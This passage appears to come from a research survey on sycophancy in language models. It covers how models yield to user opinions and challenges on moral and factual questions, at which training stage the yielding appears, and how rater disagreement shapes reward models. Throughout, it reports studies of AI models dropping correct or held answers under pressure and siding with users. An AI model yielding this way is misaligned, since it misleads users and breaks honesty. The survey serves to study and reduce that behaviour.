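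Huang and Zhang found that inserting a rationale the model had written for its majority verdict gave little extra protection. The opinion's effect was only 3.1 points smaller on average than when they inserted the verdict alone. Filler of the same length, with a claim of careful thought but no argument, produced much of the same reduction.

The boundary in this study is the model's, so a story could be near one model's boundary and far from another's even though human opinion about it is the same. The stories come from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions with consensus labels, so people presumably agree about most of them.

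van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used questions that are more likely to divide people: 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They too measured ambiguity by asking four models repeatedly. The more a model's verdicts varied, the more often it changed its verdict when they rewrote the post, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most.

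They changed the story itself, so their results are better evidence about instability than about pushback. Retelling a post from another point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts, compared with 7.5 percent for trivial edits. One change, adding a sentence in which the narrator denied having done anything wrong, does resemble a user's opinion, but it often moved the verdict toward blaming the narrator. An unstable judgment evidently does not always move toward the user.

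### Nearby and distant views

A model answering a yes-or-no question cannot partly concede. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They then reminded each model of its answer and argued for a different position, one to six steps away.

Six of the eight models moved 31 to 50 percent of the way toward the argued position when it was one or two steps away, but only 7 to 24 percent when it was four or more steps away. Qwen-2.5 moved about 40 percent of the way at either distance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the reverse pattern, moving 4 percent of the way when the gap was small and 28 percent when it was large. In the forum comment example, a model following the usual pattern might move from "clearly offensive" to "somewhat offensive" but not to "harmless". Some of this movement may have been reasonable, because the models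 had been given arguments. Bayesian tests of revision try to distinguish reasonable changes from unreasonable ones.

Wang and Koch also tested whether a model's initial confidence predicted how much probability it moved to the argued position. Confidence was a significant predictor in only one of the seven models where they could estimate its effect. They could not estimate it for the eighth, Qwen-3.7-Max, because its confidence hardly varied. For nearly every dilemma, that model gave almost all its probability to one point on the scale. Opposing arguments still lowered the probability of its original answer by an average of 0.375.

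This near-certainty may be partly misleading. When Wang and Koch reworded 15 of the dilemmas twice, Qwen-3.7-Max chose the same point under all three wordings in only 60 percent of cases. A probability close to 1 means that the model will give the same answer to the same wording, but it may still not have a settled view of the dilemma.

For comparison, Wang and Koch repeated the experiment with 17 factual questions and four of the models. Distance had no significant effect in three of them, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move toward the argued position. They conclude that the distance effect is specific to moral judgment. This is plausible, but the factual test was weak. They kept only questions that all four models answered correctly with at least 70 percent confidence. The facts were also binary, so an argument for position 3 or 4 made little sense. Three of the models barely moved at any distance,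 so a distance effect would have been hard to detect.

Another of their experiments varied disagreement among other speakers in the conversation, rather than among annotators. Three copies of the same model argued for or against the original model's view. In five stronger models, confidence in the original view rose even when two of the three copies opposed it. When all three opposed it, confidence fell in three of those five models. In two weaker models, each additional opponent reduced confidence by about the same amount. The stronger models therefore seem to have held their view more firmly when the other speakers were visibly divided. No one has shown that disagreement in training labels has a similar effect, but this result is a reason not to assume that all disagreement makes models yield.

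### Subjective and objective questions

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six models on about 3,000 objective questions, such as mathematics problems, and about 3,000 with no agreed answer, including everyday moral dilemmas and questions about social values. Each model was tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, though only OpenAI's o3-mini was built as a reasoning model. The user's opinion came with the question, as in "I think the answer is B, but I'm curious what you think", so the study did not test pushback against an answer the model had already given.

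The researchers report more yielding on subjective questions than on objective ones, and their counts support this for all six models when the models reasoned first. Among answers classified as either following or resisting the user, the models followed the user in 13 to 46 percent of answers to subjective questions and 1 to 23 percent of answers to objective ones. For o3-mini, the shares were 13 and 1 percent.

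Results were less consistent across models when they answered directly, without reasoning first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the user on 1 percent of subjective questions and 7 percent of objective ones, while Gemma 2 yielded at nearly the same rate on both. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning generally reduced yielding, but on subjective questions it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 1 to 22 percent. When reasoning led a model to side with the user on these questions, it often listed the advantages of the user's option and left out the drawbacks.

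Uncertainty could account for part of the gap. On objective questions, the models followed a wrong suggestion more often when their original answer had been wrong, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign of low confidence. When answering directly, for example, o3-mini followed the user on 13 percent of the questions it had got wrong and 5 percent of those it had got right.

The number of options may also have contributed. The example subjective questions have two options, while the objective ones have three to five. With two options, a user who disagrees with the model always suggests its second choice. With five, the user may suggest an answer that the model considers very unlikely, so the model's probabilities would have to shift further for it to switch.

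In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) compared nine models' answers to moral and factual questions, each with two options. They added claims that experts or most people endorsed an answer, but gave no reason for the answer. When these claims were strong, the models changed 37.1 percent of moral answers that had matched the benchmark's label and 31.8 percent of correct factual answers. The moral rate was higher in seven of the nine models.

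They then looked only at answers to which the model had given a probability above 0.9. The gap widened, with 41.2 percent for moral questions and 19.3 percent for factual ones. It also remained on questions where at least seven of the nine models had originally agreed, at 34.3 against 28.2 percent. This is the best evidence that the type of question matters apart from the model's uncertainty.

However, the models' moral answers matched the labels only 50.3 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The labels in ETHICS, the source of the questions, reflect a consensus, so a model that understood the task should have done better. A high probability may have reflected something other than a moral judgment, such as a preference for the option marked A. If so, the two groups of confident answers were not equally firm in any useful sense.

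Kim and Flanigan also found that models followed claims about moral questions equally often whether the claims supported or contradicted the label. That is less surprising if the models' original answers were almost unrelated to the labels. It is also debatable whether a model should ignore what most people think. Majority opinion is some evidence about whether a comment would generally cause offense, even though it cannot change a fact of chemistry.

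### When confidence fails to predict a flip

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against uncertainty as the main explanation. Hu and Qu asked six open models questions with answer keys, then inserted six unattributed lines that each asserted the same wrong answer. These lines overturned 66.5 percent of correct answers, while asking the models to check their answers overturned 10.3 percent.

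Initial confidence only weakly predicted which answers would flip. Hu and Qu measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer that flipped had lower initial confidence than one that did not. The median was 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Even among answers with a probability above 0.99, between 52 and 70 percent flipped.

These results are compatible with the arithmetic of lead and push. A push of around 1 overturns a 60 percent answer but not a 90 percent one, so confidence predicts flips well. A push of 6 overturns both, and a 99 percent answer too, so confidence is a poor predictor because almost every lead is too small. Any push that flipped an answer held at 99 percent must have been at least 4.6. When the post-trained models gave up firm answers after a user named an alternative, the push was probably also large enough to overturn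 almost any lead.

The measure of confidence also matters, because a model's wording may predict yielding better than the confidence it reports. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), models judging other models' replies reported high confidence in all their decisions, but persuasion reversed 49 percent of them. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that answers with more hedging words before any challenge were more likely to change afterward.

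So far, consistency across repeated answers has been a better predictor of yielding than token probability. Huang and Zhang sampled the same question many times, as did van Nuenen and Sachdeva, and both studies found a clear relation between consistency and later changes of answer. Token probabilities in post-trained models are often so close to 1 that they barely distinguish one question from another. But the studies also applied different pressure, and six repetitions of a wrong answer are a harsher test than one mild opinion, so the choice of confidence measure can't fully explain the difference in results.

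### Yielding and annotators' votes

No published study appears to compare how often a model yields on each item with how annotators' votes split on that item. The studies above mostly measure whether a model is unsure, and some compare broad types of question, but neither is a good substitute for the votes themselves.

Alies and colleagues trained classifiers on majority labels and found them hardly less certain where annotators disagreed. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) found no visible relation between the spread of language models' answers and the spread of human labels on ChaosNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another. Those models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a finding that models yield when they are unsure doesn't by itself show that they yield on questions that divide people.

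A few studies come closer to answering this question. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) had one model try to talk another out of its decision. When Llama 3.1 70B tried to persuade Claude 3 Haiku, the measured change was 0.49 on highly ambiguous moral scenarios and 0.06 on clear ones. The difference is large, but it comes from one pair of models, and Claude 3 Haiku was among the easiest to persuade.

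The scenarios were also ambiguous by design. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), which created them, defined a highly ambiguous scenario as one with two potentially unfavorable actions. One hundred were written by hand, and a language model generated more. Such scenarios probably divide people, but the definition doesn't distinguish a 55–45 split from a 90–10 one. A model is also likely to be less sure about them, so the comparison cannot separate its uncertainty from human disagreement.

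*Stability vs. Manipulability* grouped cases by whether several model judges had initially agreed. Persuasion reversed 43 percent of decisions where the judges had agreed and 75 percent where they had not. The second group had only 17 pairs of replies, and the disagreement was between models rather than people.

The data for a direct test already exist. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes 3,113 ChaosNLI items with 100 human labels each, which is enough to estimate a split to within about ten percentage points. For 500 of these items, another data set distinguishes labeling errors from genuine variation, so researchers could also exclude disagreement caused by carelessness. The main drawback is that ChaosNLI contains few easy cases for comparison, because it includes only items on which just three of the original five annotators agreed.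 Its questions are also about the meaning of sentences, and people may disagree about meaning for different reasons than they disagree about offensiveness.

Moral questions could fill that gap. Fifty-six of Wang and Koch's dilemmas have about 309 human responses each, though their analysis of yielding sorts cases by distance from the model's own answer rather than by how much people disagree. Reddit verdicts offer more material, and they show why vote shares alone may not be enough. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) measures both how evenly commenters split and how sure they sound, and gives an example in which the minority was more certain than the majority. If 40 percent of people label a comment harmless, that share could likewise reflect firm beliefs or weak opinions.

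A useful test would record how people voted on each item and how large a lead the model gives its answer over the alternatives, then have a user object to that answer. If human disagreement matters only because it makes models unsure, models should yield equally often on answers with equal leads, however the votes split. If models have learned to give way on contested questions, they should yield more often where people are divided, even when their own leads are large. Neither result would show whether the training labels were responsible, because models are also trained on ordinary text that contains these disputes.

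## At which stage of training does yielding appear?

Disputed labels can cause yielding only if yielding increases during a stage that trains on them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training can both use labels that people disagree about. If yielding has fully developed before the model trains on any instruction data, it must have another source. The developers of a few open models have released a checkpoint from each stage, so researchers can measure yielding before and after each one.

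### Factual questions, opinions and advice

Yang and colleagues ran three tests on the released training stages of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B for *Don't Blame The Preferences*. SycEval gives the model mathematics problems and medical questions, and follows each right answer with an argument for a wrong one. In a test by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their beliefs and asks which side the model takes on a question in politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of replies that side with the user. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice and similar posts, and scores replies on whether they comfort the user, avoid direct guidance and accept the user's premise.

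After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. The 92 percent figure somewhat overstates SFT's share, because a model that ignored the user would still score about 50 on the opinion test. Tülu 3 scored 84.8 on that test after SFT and 92.0 after preference training. Measured from 50, its score after SFT was 83 percent of its later score.

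The scores, in percent, moved in different directions for different types of question:

| Questions | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SmolLM3 | 65.6 | 37.0 | 30.7 | 25.2 |
| | OLMo 3 | 76.8 | 46.9 | 53.5 | 60.6 |
| | Tülu 3 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| Medicine | SmolLM3 | 66.1 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| | OLMo 3 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
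| | Tülu 3 | 61.2 | 79.6 | 69.9 | 71.9 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Between the base model and SFT, all three models yielded less on mathematics, by 27 to 30 points, and more on opinion and advice questions. This roughly fits the label hypothesis. People who write example replies agree about the answer to a sum, but not about politics or how to treat a difficult relative, so a model could learn from their examples to hold firm on mathematics and yield on opinions and advice.

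The medical questions fit the pattern less well. They have reference answers, yet yielding on them rose by 18 to 20 points in two models and by 2.6 points, within the margin of error, in OLMo 3. The combined SycEval score nevertheless fell in all three models. In Tülu 3 it fell from 59.0 to 50.9, but the scores imply that mathematics' share of the initially correct answers grew from about a third to more than half. With the base model's mix of questions, the combined score would have risen to about 62.

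Mathematics and medicine also differ when the user is correcting a wrong answer. When OLMo 3 had made a mistake in mathematics and the user argued for the right answer, it accepted the correction 72 percent of the time as a base model and 38 percent after SFT. In medicine the figure rose from 63 to 85 percent. The other two models changed in the same directions. SFT seems to have made these models less likely to yield on mathematics and more likely to yield on medicine, whether or not the user was right. The effect may depend on whether a model can work out an answer for itself, rather than on whether people dispute it.

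The tests also differ too much for a clean comparison between facts and opinions. In the opinion test, the user's beliefs come before the question, and the user never pushes back. The test also doesn't record what the model would have said without those beliefs. In SycEval, half of the arguments also come before the model's answer, in a fresh conversation. For the other half, the base models had to continue a transcript that ended with "Revised Answer:", which strongly suggests that the answer should change, while the later checkpoints got an ordinary conversation. Some of the fall in mathematics may therefore come from the change of format.

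For the advice test, Yang and colleagues discarded incoherent replies from the base models, keeping only 15 to 48 percent. The filtering did not create the rise, since without it the base scores would have been even lower, at 30 to 38. But most of the rise came from comforting the user and avoiding direct guidance, and a model can comfort someone without giving up its judgment. On general requests for advice, 91 to 94 percent of the coherent base replies already accepted the user's premise, compared with 90 to 96 percent of replies after SFT.

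The table also omits SmolLM3's midtraining stage on reasoning data. After that stage, the model yielded on only 8.2 percent of mathematics rebuttals and sided with the user on 96.1 percent of opinion questions. SFT then raised yielding on mathematics to 37.0 percent and lowered agreement on opinions to 91.8 percent, so in this model it moved both scores in the opposite direction from the one the table suggests. OLMo 3's biggest rise on opinions, 11.7 points, came even later, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where annotators' disagreements about offensiveness or politics should have little influence.

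### What the training data can show

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of the behavior. They computed the average difference between a model's activations when its answer sided with the user and when it did not, then measured how far each data set's examples pointed in that direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average in two of the three models, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring data sets for each model came from SFT.

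These scores give little support to the label hypothesis. The top data sets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 contain mathematics word problems with undisputed answers, many of them about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his three children to the pool. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring examples often include named people and words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a friendly tone. If it does track yielding, much of the relevant data has labels that nobody disputes.

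A high score for yielding after SFT does not rule out preference training as a cause. Other language models wrote a sizable portion of the SFT replies, and those models had already gone through preference training. A model trained to imitate their replies could learn to yield from them.

### Which questions a model yields on

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* followed 30 lineages, each a path from a base model to a release, through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The researchers gave each checkpoint a short moral story and inserted a verdict as if the model had given it. The user then stated an opinion, made a bare challenge or offered a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The paper measured yielding as how much more likely the model was to drop the inserted verdict after an opinion or challenge than after a neutral remark.

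Models in most lineages already yielded before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when developers added instruction data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27 points. Between base model and release, the effect changed by a median of 11 points, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

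Disputed labels could have contributed to the jump in yielding during OLMo 3's midtraining, before SFT, since instruction data can contain them. But midtraining introduced about two dozen sources at once, so the timing alone doesn't show which of them caused the jump. Yielding also stayed low in Apertus, even though its pretraining text included instruction-style material too.

The same study also tested 240 factual claims in the same way, so its comparison between facts and moral questions is fairer than the one between SycEval and the opinion test. From the base model to OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the effect of an opposing opinion fell by up to 15 points on moral stories but rose from 39 to 50 on factual claims. In the 32B version, the effect on factual claims fell from 35 to 29. These results differ from the earlier pattern and contradict a general rule that post-training makes models firmer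 about facts and softer about values, although people may not disagree much about the moral stories, which again come from ETHICS.

Average yielding says little about which questions a model yields on. To study this, the researchers tried to predict how strongly each story would move a released model, using an earlier checkpoint or a related model as the source. They began with the source's second verdicts when nobody applied pressure, then added how much pressure had moved the source on each story. The score is the share of the remaining squared error that this addition removes:

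share removed = 1 − (error with the pressure results) / (error without them)

For Tülu 3 8B's responses to an opposing opinion, a second prediction that used the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85 percent of the error left by the first. Using the SFT checkpoint instead removed 44 percent, and using the base model removed 3 percent. Using Meta's own chat model, which was built from the same Llama 3.1 base, removed 19 percent. For bare challenges, using the preference-stage checkpoint removed 73 percent, and using Meta's model removed only 1 percent.

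The 85 percent figure mainly shows that the final round of reinforcement learning changed little, since only that round separates that checkpoint from the released model. The gap between 44 and 85 percent is more informative, because it means that preference training substantially changed which stories swayed the model, even though other studies find that it slightly lowered Tülu 3's overall yielding.

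Models built on Llama 3.1 8B can differ widely in how much they yield. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. After an opposing opinion, the chance that Hermes 3 would drop its planted verdict rose from 12 to 94 percent, while the chance for Meta's chat model rose from 49 to 60 percent.

Five versions of OLMo 3 7B skipped SFT and preference training, going straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Using the base model to predict them removed 33 to 94 percent of the remaining error. SFT and preference training therefore seem to cause most of the rearrangement, though the researchers say they have not isolated a causal ingredient.

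Disputed labels could still have an effect that averages miss, because two recipes with different labels could produce models that yield equally often but on different questions. If models yielded on a story simply because it divides people, siblings should be moved by much the same stories, and they mostly weren't. But this evidence is limited, because the calculation first sets aside whatever the source's unpressured answers predict, and those answers may already reflect how debatable a story is. Much of the pattern tracks how a model behaves without pressure, as the weak-judgment account predicts. Within each released model, unpressured behavior explained a median of 71 percent of the differences between moral stories in the effect of an opposing opinion, and 45 percent for factual claims.

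### Why base models look both firm and pliable

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that yielding to a bare challenge was largely absent from the base models. The study that found yielding usually precedes post-training tested whether models would give up something different, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

The stage study of exam questions tested whether models would keep correct answers that they had chosen themselves, usually from four options. Under a bare challenge, three base models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, mostly gave up no more than a fifth of their answers, and almost none of their firmest ones. The comparison leaves out a fourth base model, OLMo 2, because it stopped answering with a letter.

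In the study of moral stories, someone else had written the verdict, and half the time the model would have chosen the other one. Each story had only two possible verdicts, like the two-option exam questions on which base models did yield to a bare challenge. The largest effects came when the user stated the opposite verdict. In OLMo 3 7B, "Are you sure?" had barely more effect than the neutral remark.

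The high base scores in SycEval have a similar explanation. Its arguments always include a specific answer, and some add a claim of expertise or an invented citation. A base model continues text, so it is likely to repeat an answer just asserted there.

Pretraining seems to be enough for a model to follow a stated view, or to abandon a verdict it never held. The tendency to drop its own correct answer when someone expresses doubt comes mostly from post-training, and was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training then reduced this yielding in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 the yielding grew at every stage. The two-option results suggest that some yielding on a label such as "offensive" would occur even if no annotator had ever labeled a comment.

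### A rise that split votes cannot explain

Comparing released checkpoints cannot separate the effects of different ingredients within a training stage. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, retrained models with one ingredient changed. They measured yielding on 1,000 exam questions that every model first answered correctly, using 11 challenges that ranged from "Are you sure?" to demands that the model admit its mistake.

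OLMo 3 7B yielded on 12 percent of these exchanges after SFT and on 32 percent after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. In about half of the pairs, a fixed rule labeled the reply from Qwen3 32B as preferred and the reply from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. GPT-4.1 judged most of the others. The fixed-rule pairs caused most of the rise in yielding.

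The two Qwen models differ in more than quality. The large one yields 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO rewards a student model for making preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones, compared with where it started. When one teacher writes all the preferred replies and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the data is

ln(probability of the reply under the preferred teacher / probability under the rejected teacher)

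The student can raise this reward by becoming more like the first teacher and less like the second in every respect, including how readily it yields. Blank and colleagues therefore predicted that the student's yielding would follow the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' yielding rates. For the two Qwen models, this log-ratio is ln 22.5, or about 3.1. Across 15 newly trained students with different pairs of teachers, the log-ratio explained 76 percent of the variation in yielding.

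After DPO with the large model's replies labeled as preferred over the small model's, the student yielded 35 percent of the time. With the labels reversed on the same replies, it yielded 0.6 percent of the time, well below the SFT level. SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the increase depended on the contrast between the two teachers as well as on what the preferred one wrote.

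The preference pairs did not appear to reward yielding. Only 4 percent were multi-turn conversations, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. Preferred replies agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones. When exactly one of the two replies endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for yielding, judging by the models' activations, did not reduce it.

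This experiment isolates one cause of yielding, the developers' choice of which model writes the better replies. Choosing a yielding model can alone make a preference stage more than double yielding on factual questions. Disagreement among annotators did not cause this increase, because no person voted on the fixed-rule pairs.

It also changes how to read the small effects of preference training in the other studies. A GPT judge chose the winning replies for Tülu 3, and DPO on those pairs slightly lowered yielding. When Blank and colleagues replaced the replies with ones from the two Qwen models, yielding more than doubled from the SFT level. SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's preference data. None of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested therefore offers much evidence about preference training on comparisons that divided human raters. The second route from disputed labels to yielding requires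 that kind of training.

### From stages to disputed labels

None of these studies recorded how much people disagreed about the training items, but the stage at which yielding appears can still rule out some explanations. Split human votes did not cause the rise from OLMo 3's fixed-rule pairs, and they can't explain yielding that a model showed before it saw any labels. Disputed labels could explain the rises at SFT, but so could polite example replies, imitation of models that already yield, and the switch to a chat format. A rise confined to contested questions would not show that disputed labels were the cause, since people may write more deferential replies to such questions even when the labels are unanimous.

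Researchers could test the SFT stage by training one copy of a model on disputed items and another on undisputed ones. They could identify these items by tracing labeled examples in a public training mix back to the original votes, where those survive. The two sets would need to match in task, wording and number of examples. Preference training can't be tested the same way if the data records only a single winner for each pair, because changing how evenly the raters split, while keeping the replies and winners the same, would leave the training data identical. Disagreement can then affect the model only by changing which reply wins, how often each reply wins across similar pairs, or how much weight a comparison receives.

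## What happens when raters disagree about which reply is better?

In preference training, disagreements among raters affect the language model only through the comparisons the raters record. If a reward model is trained on those comparisons first, the disputed ones can make the language model more likely to yield to users only by raising the scores the reward model gives to replies that side with the user.

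### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The difference between the scores is therefore a log-odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters split evenly, the difference between the two replies' scores that matches their vote is zero. The matching difference is 0.41 for a vote of six to four and 2.20 for nine to one, and no finite difference matches a unanimous vote. Training uses the same cross-entropy penalty as a classifier, so training on majority labels keeps increasing the difference, as it did with the lead on the forum comment.

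Each reply has the same score in every comparison, which limits the votes the formula can match. If A beats B six to four, and B beats C by the same margin, the difference between the scores of A and C has to be 0.81, which predicts a vote of about 69 to 31. Raters may vote otherwise, especially if they judge the first pair on tone and the second on accuracy. No set of scores can then match all three votes, and more data will not remove the error.

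### How often raters disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two public collections of human comparisons. Four annotators had compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies in MultiPref, and three to five had scored each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The study counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different replies and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that measure, annotators were divided on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so models trained on it don't learn from them.

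The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair. These were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
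| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

Annotators also split over whether and how a model should refuse a request, mainly in MultiPref.

Most of these disputes have little to do with contested questions. Two people can agree that a comment is offensive and still disagree about whether the explanation should take one sentence or five. The list also has no category for replies that side with the user. One example comes close. A user asks why Latinos are "privileged", and one reply says that Latinos, like everyone, can have privilege, while the other corrects the assumption in the question. The second route from disputed labels to yielding depends on comparisons like this one, which the study did not count separately.

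### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on both collections, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's vote as a separate example. On held-out pairs, they recorded the probability each model gave to the reply it scored higher. This probability can't fall below 50 percent, and it should be 50 percent when annotators are evenly split.

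| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Annotators were divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

On MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority labels was as confident about pairs that divided raters as about pairs they agreed on. Its average confidence of 80 percent on the divided pairs corresponds to a score difference of roughly 1.4, though many of them should have had a difference near zero. Training on all the votes lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pair, but there was still hardly any difference between them. Classifiers trained on soft labels had much the same problem with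 the Arabic comments. On HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower for divided pairs, as expected.

The models did better at recognizing ties, which suggests a reason for the failure. Tied replies are often similar, while replies that divide raters may differ in obvious ways, such as length. A reward model that has learned that longer replies usually win will then give the two very different scores, even though some raters dislike the length.

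Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also found that recording disagreement shrinks score differences in general. They trained Bradley-Terry models on four collections, and the differences were smaller with soft labels than with majority labels. This fits the earlier results, where the differences were smaller with all votes than with majority labels in every row of the table. The earlier study also shows that the shrinkage is not specific to the divided pairs.

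Using a language model as the rater does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested a common setup in which a language model compares two replies and may declare a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 74 percent of the pairs that human raters disagreed on and 73 percent of the pairs they agreed on. On unclear requests, another language-model judge gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings and 6.9 to replies that asked the user to clarify. Such judges supply many of the comparisons in current preference data, so a model can learn their preferences among reasonable replies without any human having compared those replies.

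### What an even split can mean

Even if a reward model learned to give equal scores to two replies that split raters evenly, it would still not represent why the raters split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that produce the same 50–50 vote. Raters may choose almost at random, they may belong to two camps with firm and opposite views, or they may consider the replies equal and pick one only because the form requires it. The paper proves that anonymous votes between two options cannot distinguish these cases, however many votes there are.

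Two changes to data collection would help. One is to let raters decline to choose, which reveals the hidden ties. The other is to ask some raters the same question twice. If raters choose at random, two answers from one person differ as often as answers from two people, which is half the time for an even split. If they belong to firm camps, one person's answers never differ. In general,

disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = τ / 2

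where τ measures how much raters' lasting preferences vary. It is 0 when everyone chooses at random and 1 when the population divides evenly into firm camps. The researchers tested this only on simulated data. In practice, raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the camps look firmer than they are.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of replies, both by comparing the replies directly and by rating each one separately. Two students judged each pair. The same student favored the same reply under both methods 60 percent of the time, while two different students agreed 59 percent of the time in the direct comparison and 54 percent with separate ratings. On a measure that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, students were more consistent with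 themselves (0.50) than with each other (about 0.4). Some of their preferences therefore seem to last, but many do not, or depend on how the question is asked.

The pairs that raters disagreed on also changed with the method. Disagreement under one method correlated with disagreement under the other at only 0.2. Two votes per pair are too few to measure disagreement well, so the true correlation is probably higher. Even so, a divided vote on a pair of replies is weak evidence that the underlying question divides people.

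The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes stable preferences from weak ones that depend on context, and from answers that reflect no preference. The last kind could affect whether a model yields to its users. A rater who has no opinion about the substance may decide by tone, and a reply that gives way politely may then win because raters had little reason to vote against it.

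### Scores with a spread

Zhang and colleagues tried to represent disagreement by giving each reply a range of scores. Their model predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply, as though each rater drew a score from a bell curve. The difference between two replies' scores also follows a bell curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training brings the predicted share of each judgment close to its actual share among the annotators.

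Two replies can have the same average score because raters are indifferent or because they are sharply split. A Bradley-Terry model would give a difference of zero in both cases, but the standard deviation of the difference distinguishes them. If it is 0.2, about 99 percent of raters should call the pair a tie. If it is 2, only 20 percent should, while 23 percent should strongly prefer the first reply and another 23 percent the second.

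To test this, the researchers used AUROC to measure how well each model could tell divided pairs from agreed ones. A score of 0.5 is again no better than chance. On MultiPref, the standard Bradley-Terry model scored 0.46 and the new model scored 0.62. Two much larger public reward models, with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.49 and 0.40. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65, against 0.49 for the best standard model. The gain was about 0.16 on both collections, but a model that scores 0.62 still makes many mistakes.

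The extra information in the labels mattered. An earlier version of the method, which ignored ties and treated slight and strong preferences alike, reached only 0.55 on MultiPref and was also much worse at predicting which reply annotators preferred. According to Fang and colleagues, this is partly because simple comparisons cannot determine the size of the spread. If every average and standard deviation doubles, the probability that one reply beats another stays the same.

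Their remedy adds two rough quality labels to each reply, one for whether it passes a low bar and one for a high bar. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with the best version of this method chose the better reply on 82 percent of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 72 percent for Bradley-Terry with soft labels. On a second test, PPE-P, it did no better than Bradley-Terry with soft labels. The quality labels came from other AI models, so the spread may partly reflect those models' standards rather than disagreement among people.

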